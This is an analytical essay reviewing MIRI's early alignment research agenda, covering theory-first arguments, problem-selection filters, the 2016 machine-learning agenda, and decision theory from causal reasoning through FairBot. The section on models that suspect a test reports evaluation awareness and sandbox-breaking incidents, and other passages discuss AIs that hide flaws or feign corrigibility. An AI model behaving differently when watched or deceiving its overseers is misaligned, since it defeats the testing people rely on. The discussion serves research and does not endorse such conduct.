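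Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions and would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistics. He then gave an example from the history of AI. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written databases of logical statements with many improvised rules. They too could have said that the world was uncertain and that improvised rules were the best anyone could do. But Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which. If a disease D causes both fever F and a cough C, for example, the model is

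P(D, F, C) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(C | D)

A programmer can use three small factors to calculate how likely the disease is given any combination of symptoms. Soares thought AI still lacked other tools as important as this one.

Cannell, speaking from memory, answered that graphical models had quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision and speech recognition, he said, improvised systems dominated for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. If he is right, Soares's example shows that theory can improve on a collection of rules of thumb, but not that engineers have to wait for the theory.

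Soares gave other examples of theory coming first. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what machines can compute before there were electronic computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous foundation. He picked these cases because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. Probability is also an awkward example, since insurers were using it long before Kolmogorov's work in the 1930s. Practice also came before theory with steam engines, which were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824.

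Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often preceded theory. They claim only that theory must come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. Anaesthesia is a counterexample to this claim. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, and scientists still do not fully understand general anaesthetics. Doctors made them much safer through trials, monitoring and experience. But superintelligent systems, unlike anaesthetics, search for unforeseen solutions and could do more damage than people can recover from. The case for theory first therefore depends on these two differences.

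In 2015 Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation, but allowed that the answer might be "just a big neural net". Today's strongest systems are much closer to the second answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and engineers did not have to solve MIRI's list of problems before training them. This supports Cannell's view of how people would make AI capable. It is weaker evidence against the agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein had written that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce superintelligence, but doubted that anyone could align a system built that way.

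Cannell thought that experiments could also solve the safety problem. He suggested testing a population of 100 childlike AGIs and letting the safest designs spread as the population became larger and more intelligent. The commenter eli_sennesh replied that people would first need a way to state safety properties that would still hold when the system got more resources, and Soares endorsed this reply.

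If a system fails in a fraction ε of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails in less than one in 1,000 cases, provided that the tests are a fair sample of the cases it will encounter. Yudkowsky worried about context change, meaning that a much more capable system would encounter different cases. In response, Cannell proposed repeating the experiments at every scale. He thought strong guarantees might be impossible, but he admitted that nobody could experiment on AGI yet and that the time for doing so might be short.

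David Krueger, who also took part in the discussion, doubted experiments for another reason. An AI might behave well only until it had won people's trust and found a nearly foolproof plan. But he did not think MIRI's method was the obvious alternative, because he thought the solutions that learning programs find are too complex to understand only as approximations to a simple ideal.

### Models that suspect a test

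Evaluators of current models are running into more than one kind of limit. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to get a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough. METR still concluded, partly from other evidence, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Harder tasks might provide an upper limit, and making them doesn't seem to require a new theory of agents.

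A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The calculation about 3,000 tests assumes that the results are a fair sample of what the model will do in use. If a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, that assumption is false, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

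Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model does not express. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which read some of what is going on inside a neural network, to review transcripts of the model's behaviour in an automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. A LessWrong user, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the company's report on the new model:

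| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These numbers do not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. A model could notice a test and still act as it would anywhere else, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount its safety test results.

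Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations nevertheless made Anthropic less certain, so in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Evaluations can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour before a catastrophe happens, as Cannell hoped. But the incidents also surprised the people running the evaluations, a problem Soares and Fallenstein had warned about.

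Interpretability readings differ from both ordinary tests of behaviour and the kind of formal account that the agenda asks for. In 2015 Soares knew that many researchers were working on tools to make neural networks more transparent, and he wanted people to be able to inspect a powerful search process before using it. Good enough tools might let developers see that a model is treating a situation as a test and correct for it. But they would still have to decide what they wanted the model to do in situations they had not foreseen.

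## How the problems were chosen and machine learning left out

Even if theory should come before testing, researchers still have to choose which theory to work on, and Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to do so. They considered program verification vital, but it failed to meet one of the criteria, so a topic's absence from the agenda does not mean they thought it unimportant.

### Four filters

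In the first version of the agenda, the filters appear in the closing discussion. In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein put them together near the start. A topic passes all four if it is:

- *tractable*, meaning that it contains concrete open problems on which people can make progress now
- *uncrowded*, meaning that few people work on it and ordinary AI research may never solve it
- *focused*, meaning that it would help people design aligned systems in particular, and not just intelligent systems in general
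- *unsafe to delegate*, meaning that people cannot safely leave it to the AI systems that come before the one they want to align.

In the 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, Soares gave only three filters. He kept "tractable", but limited it to mathematical research. "Uncrowded" now meant only that normal work on AI capabilities was unlikely to address the problem. He renamed the delegation filter "critical" and dropped "focused", perhaps because his question about what unlimited computing power could not solve made it redundant. He thought the problems this question ruled out, including those that deep learning had recently made manageable, mattered mainly for making AI more capable. He called the three filters "usually uncontroversial" and expected people to dispute the question about computing power instead.

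The table shows whether six kinds of research pass each of the original four filters, and "yes" means a pass. Soares and Fallenstein give the verdicts marked "stated" for that particular topic and those marked "group" for all the agenda's topics together. The verdicts marked "inferred" are based on their other remarks or on the state of the field at the time.

| Research | Tractable | Uncrowded | Focused on alignment | Unsafe to delegate |
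|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program verification | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | Partly (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |
| Computer vision | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (stated) |
| Transparency tools for neural networks | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Value learning | Partly (stated) | Yes (group) | Yes (group) | Yes (group) |
| Decision theory | Yes (stated) | Yes (group) | Yes, with a concession (stated) | Yes (stated) |
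| Corrigibility | Yes (stated) | Yes (group) | Yes (group) | Yes (stated) |

Program verification uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but leave it out of the agenda mainly because "a vibrant community" already studies it. MIRI's three researchers could add little to that work. Machines could safely write many of the proofs, since a computer can check them, but people would still have to decide what the software should do.

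The judgment that work on transparency tools was crowded is based on Soares's remark in 2015 that many researchers were already doing it. Delegating this work to an AI system looks risky because a system that is hiding something could build tools that fail to find it.

Value learning was only partly tractable because some of its questions, such as how to act when unsure what is right, were still largely philosophical. MIRI gave the topic low priority in 2015 even though it was on the list, so the filters used to choose problems did not determine how much work each one got.

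Whether a topic counts as "uncrowded" also depends on how narrowly it is described. Philosophers had studied decision theory for centuries, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, but nobody had a satisfactory account of what would happen if a fixed program did something other than what it does. Parts of machine learning were also uncrowded when described that narrowly.

### Why machine learning stayed out

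Soares and Fallenstein had several reasons for leaving machine learning to others. The simplest was that universities and large companies were already improving learning systems, so a few more people would hardly have mattered. Most of this work also made AI more capable in general, and Soares and Fallenstein worried that people might understand intelligence well enough to build a very powerful system before they could build an aligned one. Competing teams would then have a reason to neglect safety.

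These are good reasons not to work on making image recognition more accurate, but they don't rule out research on making learning systems safe, which few people were doing. Soares and Fallenstein themselves said that people were putting comparatively little effort into aligning superintelligence. To justify leaving out safety research on neural networks as well, Soares and Fallenstein needed an argument about what future AI would be like.

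Part of that argument is that nobody knew how smarter-than-human systems would be designed. Without working designs, MIRI's researchers wrote, it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning real systems. Such systems might arrive in ten years or in a hundred, and by then the neural networks of 2014 might be obsolete. MIRI did make one bet by concentrating on software that people write from scratch and leaving aside brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of a human brain. But Soares did not want to bet on any particular kind of software.

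MIRI also left machine learning out because it thought a good theory should apply to every design. Soares's model was probability theory, which helps with any program that has to handle uncertainty, whatever its design. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the researcher Jessica Taylor describes the agenda's problems as "agnostic about the details of the system" and says they apply to machine learning as well as other possible ways of building a general reasoner.

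Not knowing what future systems will look like is a good reason to avoid basing all the research on neural networks, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone can tell which general theory the designers of those systems will need. Even a theory that is true of a system may not be much use to the people who make it. A chess programmer who knows Shannon's tree can compare every rule of thumb in the program with it, because the programmer wrote the rules. Developers who train a neural network do not write the rules it ends up using, so they have to find them before they can compare them with anything. The more AI came to depend on training, the more developers would have needed transparency tools to apply MIRI's theory, and MIRI was leaving those tools to others.

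### Theory that helps everyone

Some readers thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and expected an alignment agenda to include more about value learning or ways to constrain an AI. Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection and concede part of it. A satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty could teach people something about intelligence in general, and an ideal decision theory could give any AI system a procedure to approximate. But they argue that the same results would make it "drastically easier" to design aligned systems in particular. In the revised version, this became "markedly easier".

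The agenda's reason, drawn from chess, is that people can build something powerful out of heuristics they do not understand, but to judge whether it is safe they need to know what the heuristics should approximate. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, later supported the first point with the example of evolution, which produced human intelligence through a long series of improvements without any theory.

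The example shows that people may be able to make AI capable without theory, but theory might still help them a good deal, as MIRI's own favourite precedents suggest. Shannon's tree was the basis of programs that played better chess, and Legg's thesis encouraged DeepMind's founders to start work on AGI. So Soares and Fallenstein have a reasonable argument that alignment needs this theory, but a much weaker one that the theory would help alignment more than capability. That second argument is easier to make for corrigibility, because accepting correction does not make an agent better at its task.

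If the theory also helps people build powerful AI, publishing it could bring unsafe systems sooner, and MIRI took this possibility seriously. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that MIRI would keep a new line of exploratory safety research private at least until late that year, partly to avoid shortening the time left before AGI. By 2018, MIRI was keeping new results private by default. It had also been cautious about logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the method was not dangerous before releasing it, though she noted that it involved no practical engineering.

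That much caution suggests MIRI was not sure that its theory helped only with alignment. But most of the secrecy concerned newer work, including a search for alternatives to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks. The published theory has probably done little to speed up dangerous AI, since developers trained today's strongest systems without needing it.

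### What people can leave to machines

Soares and Fallenstein did not expect people to design a superintelligence alone, and thought smarter-than-human systems might do much of the work, including improving AI. In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky had taken this prospect as a reason to wait for better tools. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that people should start at once on whatever they could not safely hand over to AI.

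The agenda gives computer vision as an example of work that people can hand over to an AI system. Almost any agent would want to see better, whatever its goal, so it would have its own reasons to improve the software. Corrigibility is the opposite case, because an agent with an incentive to manipulate its programmers is a bad choice to design the reasoning that would remove that incentive. Soares makes the point briefly in a footnote to MIRI's 2015 post, where he says it would be hard to rely on a flawed reasoner to design one without those flaws.

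In the revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein claim more broadly that people cannot safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive them. This is plausible, but it undermines the contrast with vision, because an agent that wants good eyesight for itself could still give its makers vision software with a hidden flaw.

A better criterion is how easily people can check the result. If an untrustworthy machine gives 83 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,051, people can confirm the product with one multiplication, without trusting the machine. Vision software is harder to check, but people can test it on pictures whose contents they know. Corrigibility is harder still, because an agent that is willing to be corrected may behave exactly like one waiting for a better moment to resist.

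In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also argue that theory helps people delegate work to machines, even honest ones. Their example is Bayes' rule, which describes exactly how a perfect reasoner would revise its beliefs, though the calculation is usually too long to carry out. Someone who knows the rule can ask a machine for better approximations and compare its answers with exact ones in small cases. They think it would be much harder to give a machine the task "find good ways to update probabilities" without first understanding Bayesian reasoning.

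A simple example shows what could go wrong. Suppose people who know no probability theory want a machine to give sensible forecasts. They decide to reward it with the probability it had assigned to whatever then happened, which sounds fair. If the evidence makes rain 70% likely and the machine announces a probability p, its average reward is

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This is highest when p is 1, so the machine learns to announce certain rain whenever rain is more likely than not. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability instead, the average becomes

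0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.7. A machine could maximise either reward perfectly, but only the second one makes it report what the evidence supports. Someone needs a little theory to know which to choose.

In weather forecasting, however, people would soon notice that it stayed dry on three out of ten days when the machine had been certain of rain, and they could try another reward. Insurers and gamblers learned a good deal about probability in roughly this way. The argument against delegation is much stronger when feedback comes late or only once, as it might when an AI system decides whether to trust a more powerful successor.

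Soares and Fallenstein also consider a compromise in which people build a system that makes good enough decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust those decisions, and let it work out a better decision theory, perhaps by asking what people would have wanted. They answer that nobody yet knows enough even for this indirect approach. In their view, people may never need complete theories of decision-making or logical uncertainty, but they need to understand the obstacles well enough to be justifiably confident that the system will do the job correctly. This argument supports doing some theory before delegating, but it doesn't establish how much is enough. Karnofsky could reply that a few years with better tools would teach people more than the same years without them.

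### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

In 2014 nobody could test the argument, because no AI system could do serious research. Mathematics now provides a partial test. Anthropic's Claude models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it out so that a computer can check every step. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language designed for such checks.

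Someone who checks a proof this way does not have to trust the person or machine that wrote it. So people can delegate much of the work in pure mathematics to a reasoner without knowing whether it is reliable.

But people had already stated both of these problems, and putting a statement into Lean takes work of its own. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of the function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's mathematical library.

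Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote down, but not that the statement means what they intended. If somebody accidentally defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Mathematicians would spot the error at once because they know a great deal about the zeta function. Nobody knows enough about ideas such as "a good decision" or "an agent that accepts correction" to check a definition of them in the same way. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that people were still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

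One of the agenda's problems concerns logical priors, which are sets of starting probabilities for mathematical statements. Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear which properties such a prior should have and which it can have. Once someone has listed the properties, whether a prior can have them is a matter of proof, and today's AI systems might settle it quickly. Which properties it should have depends on what people want from a reasoner. AI could help with that too, by proposing definitions and working out their consequences until people find one they can accept or see why they must reject it. AI systems that prove theorems could therefore greatly reduce the mathematics left to human mathematicians, but that wouldn't make it safe to let them choose the definitions.

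Some projects already divide the work in this way. In Tau Ceti, which is building a library of formal mathematics, people direct the work through roadmaps, according to the Lean project's website. AI systems write and review the code, and Lean's kernel, a small program, makes the final check that the proofs are correct. The kernel can't detect poorly chosen definitions, so someone still has to judge them.

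### A second agenda

MIRI soon stopped leaving machine learning entirely to others. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new question, which was what would follow if techniques like those of current machine learning succeeded in producing AGI. That July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published the resulting agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which covers eight areas.

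| Area | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training data do not settle a case, and ask | It has seen tanks only in cloudy weather, and asks about one in sunshine |
| Robust human imitation | Do complex tasks as a person would | It answers questions as a particular person would answer them |
| Informed oversight | Help people judge what it has done | It submits a story with a list of the works it copies from |
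| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue something in the world, and not a sensor reading | It puts a sandwich in the room instead of fooling the camera |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid strange borderline cases | After studying 100 burritos, it does not make a minute one |
| Impact measures | Reach its goal with few side effects | It builds a house without pulling down the neighbours' for materials |
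| Mild optimization | Stop when the result is good enough | It settles for a 99.9% chance of success |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive people or compete for resources | It gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown |

The first three areas keep people involved in a system's decisions, and the other five are meant to make it safer when people cannot supervise it. Despite the title, the work was still largely theoretical. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that machine learning seldom offers, such as a guarantee that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

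A method called KWIK learning, for "Knows What It Knows", comes close to this in simple cases. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. It answers a new case if they all agree and asks a person otherwise. Suppose it starts with 20 hypotheses, one of them is exactly right, and people always give correct answers. Each question then eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 19 questions. It never gives a wrong answer, because it only answers when the correct hypothesis agrees with all the others it has kept.

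The guarantee fails if the truth is not among the hypotheses, since they could then all give the same wrong answer. Taylor pointed out in MIRI's talk that the truth is normally missing, because a system can't hold a full description of the universe in its memory. The 2014 agenda's work on realistic world models faces the same difficulty, since the agent is a small part of the world it has to understand. On this point, at least, MIRI was right that a theoretical gap could matter whatever the architecture.

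MIRI's *New paper* (2016) maps the topics of the two agendas onto each other, and most of the matches concern goals and tolerance of error. Ambiguity identification appears in both agendas, and "impact measures" is a new name for the older problem of giving an agent an incentive to have little effect on the world. Of the four topics in reliable agent design, realistic world models has a counterpart in the new agenda, but decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection do not.

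MIRI could work on machine learning without giving up its filters for choosing problems. Taylor and colleagues still preferred poorly explored topics, and contrasted their list with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and others that focused on problems researchers could study in existing systems. The main change was in MIRI's view of the future. Progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural network methods might be very powerful and general. Taylor gave three assumptions behind the new work: that advanced AI would still rely heavily on something like deep learning, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that people should build systems for limited tasks. She was not confident of all three, but considered them plausible enough to deserve attention. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *MIRI update and fundraising case*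 called the scenario "relatively pessimistic", because it left little time and assumed technology hardly more principled than deep learning.

MIRI's attitude to popular research topics had also become more complicated. An institute looking for neglected problems avoids topics that attract other people, but it may choose them if it wants to build a field. In August, MIRI (2016) said that one of several reasons for the new agenda was that it might encourage machine-learning researchers to work on alignment.

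MIRI did not prioritize the new agenda for long. Each year Soares scored MIRI's progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI published the scores in 2017. MIRI classed most of the machine-learning work under error tolerance or value specification.

| Area | 2015 progress | Prediction for 2016 | 2016 progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (part of realistic world models) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
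| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 |

By these figures, the abstract topics were the tractable ones. But MIRI rated its own work, and it scored the size of the largest technical result in each area, which is a poor guide to how much the result would help align a real system. The machine-learning team had also had less than a year to work.

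MIRI reported in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its work on the second agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers working on it had moved on to other projects, on good terms. By then MIRI thought it more likely that AGI would come soon and resemble current machine learning. But it put much of its new effort into looking for a different foundation, because it believed that a system built on principles like those of current AI would be too opaque to align.

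## Decision theory and choices that are logically linked

An agent that compares actions by expected utility has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will never take. The agenda's decision theory problem is to define "what would happen" precisely when the agent is a program running inside the world.

### A program that can only do one thing

Suppose the delivery robot's software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Given today's map, it takes the slow road. Anyone who knows the code and the map can work this out in advance, and gives the fast road a probability of zero. Conditional probability is then no help in comparing the roads, because

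P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

and if P(a) is zero, the right-hand side is zero divided by zero.

Some randomness in the agent's choices makes the fraction meaningful but can still mislead the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that almost always makes a poor choice and makes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it makes the best choice, its hardware is probably damaged, so the best choice looks bad to the agent even though making it would cause no damage.

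An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action only by what the action would cause. Judea Pearl developed a way to calculate this using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent fixes the value of its own action, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates only what the action affects. In the cosmic-ray example, this removes the arrow from the rays to the choice, so damage is equally likely whatever the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory the modern academic standard and note that many AI programs use it implicitly.

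The method needs a graph that represents the action as a single node, but a real machine's action comes from a huge number of transistors. If some calculations make the machine overheat, a graph without the transistors may not show that effect. Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers might be able to fix this. Their more serious objection is about agents whose choices are linked even though neither choice causes the other.

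### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff, and the first player's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now let both players be copies of one deterministic program, and let both know it. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so a causal reasoner treats the probability that the other cooperates as a fixed number q:

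EU(cooperate) = 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

EU(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting scores 1 + q more than cooperating, whatever q is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would have gotten if both had cooperated.

The calculation gives weight to impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this link to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7,336 if they work properly. To take such links into account, an agent needs logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a fixed algorithm outputs something other than what it does output. For example, if this algorithm output "defect", its copy would defect too.

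Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational, because it gives a better result whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein agree with them in one situation, when someone can reprogram one copy after the copying. That person should make the copy defect, since reprogramming it breaks the link between the two. But they think someone writing the program for both copies should make it cooperate.

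Exact copies are a special case. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability p:

EU(cooperate) = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

EU(defect) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask about a player that matches the agent's choice 98% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 2.94 and defecting 1.08. They also thought an AI could face such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works. If the programmers predict its choice with 90% accuracy and match it, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

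### Why a matching rate is not enough

In these last figures, p is the conditional probability of the other player's choice given the agent's own. An agent that bases every decision on such probabilities follows evidential decision theory. It cooperates with its copy, but it also treats a mere correlation as a reason to act.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an AI that invests in a company. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at the company, which would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter explains all this.

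Once the letter arrives, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An evidential reasoner therefore pays, although its payment cannot affect whether the scandal happened. Its expected loss, in millions of dollars and counting the cases in which no letter comes, is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

An AI that always refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 on average.

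Two programs may give the same output 98% of the time because they run nearly the same algorithm, or because they happened to face similar cases. If the first program had chosen differently, the second would probably have done so too if their algorithms were nearly the same, but not if only their cases were similar. Since the 98% figure doesn't distinguish these situations, a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to work out from the programs themselves which links hold, even if one of them is in another programming language or contains only a rough prediction of the other. Conditional probabilities also fail when an agent already knows its own output, because any other output then has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero.

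### Updateless decision theory

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong. It combines two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and stick to it.

Suppose a researcher has a computer virus that would cost both her and an AI $150 million unless the AI pays her $100 million. She predicts the AI perfectly and releases the virus only if she is sure it will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. She foresees this, so she releases the virus. An AI with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because she never releases the virus against it. The theory that recommends refusing is called "updateless" because the agent picks its policy without first updating on what it has seen.

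The second idea, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently, is to suppose that the algorithm has a different output everywhere it runs, including inside other people's predictions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to do this with formal proofs. Let A be the agent's program and E a program that describes the world, including A, and outputs the agent's payoff. The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy and a proof in Peano Arithmetic that "if A outputs this policy, then E outputs this payoff". It adopts the first policy for which a proof exists. Against a copy of itself, the agent finds no proof that either choice leads to a payoff of 5, but it finds a proof that cooperating leads to 3, because E runs A for both players. The agent therefore cooperates.

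This version can misjudge an action that provably won't be taken, because in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. The agent avoids this only because it is reasoning about itself. If Peano Arithmetic could prove that A will not defect, it could also prove that defecting leads to 5, and the agent would defect. That would contradict the proof, so no such proof exists as long as Peano Arithmetic is consistent. But suppose the same search is applied to a simple program that always outputs "low" and gets 1, when "medium" would get 2 and "high" would get 3. The search can prove that the program never outputs "medium", and therefore that "medium" leads to 3, so it may pick "medium" as the best choice.

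Soares and Fallenstein knew of other faults. The search needs unlimited computing power, and it cannot handle a world in which good policies probably, but not certainly, lead to good outcomes. Better prediction can also make the agent poorer. In one game, the agent and a person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to at most 10, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict the choice, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein did not claim to have a satisfactory theory, and were not sure that questions about logical counterfactuals have a meaningful answer.

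### Cooperation by proof

Programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code before they play. The simplest way is to cooperate only with an exact copy, but then one extra comment in the code prevents cooperation. Programs that simulate each other may never finish, because each simulation contains another. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

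Each of two FairBots cooperates only if the other provably does, so it is not obvious what they will do. The answer follows from the logician Martin Löb's theorem of 1955. If Peano Arithmetic proves □X → X, where □X means "Peano Arithmetic proves X", then it proves X. The formula □X → X can be read as "if X has a proof, then X is true".

Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second one does. The argument then has four steps:

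1. From the programs' code, Peano Arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. It follows that if A and B both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So Peano Arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. The two programs need not be identical or even written in the same language. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent does.

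FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could safely get 5. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this proof it uses a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that always cooperate, and cannot be exploited.

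No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that punishes it. The result also assumes that the players can read each other's code perfectly and have time for very long searches. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem and this kind of cooperation to agents with limited computing power. Researchers still use the basic argument, for instance in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). But Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" when they asked whether their work implies that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

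Cooperation between programs that read each other's code is also weaker support for a new decision theory than it first appears. The 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that AIs can cooperate this way without following any theory that goes beyond causes. Suppose a programmer who follows causal decision theory must submit a program to play against FairBot. The choice of program causes FairBot's response. No program can get a payoff of 5 against FairBot, so the programmer submits one that cooperates and gets 3. Causal decision theory still gives the lower payoff when the players are already running and cannot prove anything to each other.

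### Would a clever agent fix itself?

Soares and Fallenstein argue in the agenda that causal reasoning seems good enough to build a smarter-than-human system, but that such a system could keep acting badly even if its goals were right. In the expected-utility formula, the utility function U would be correct, but the probabilities that stand for "what would happen" would be wrong.

Soares and Fallenstein show that even a very intelligent agent that noticed the problem would only partly fix its own decision rule. Suppose someone is going to copy a causal reasoner at noon and make it play against its copy. At eleven it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will cause both versions to cooperate. If it hasn't made the change by one o'clock, it won't, because by then it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

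The same thing happens if a blackmailer with a virus has a copy of the agent's original code and uses it to predict what the agent will do. The agent thinks no change to itself can now affect this prediction. If it is sure the blackmail is coming, it would rather pay $100 million than refuse and lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would even pay $49 million to avoid a patch that made it refuse. So a causal reasoner has no incentive to correct some faults in its decision rule, just as an agent with the wrong goal has no incentive to correct it.

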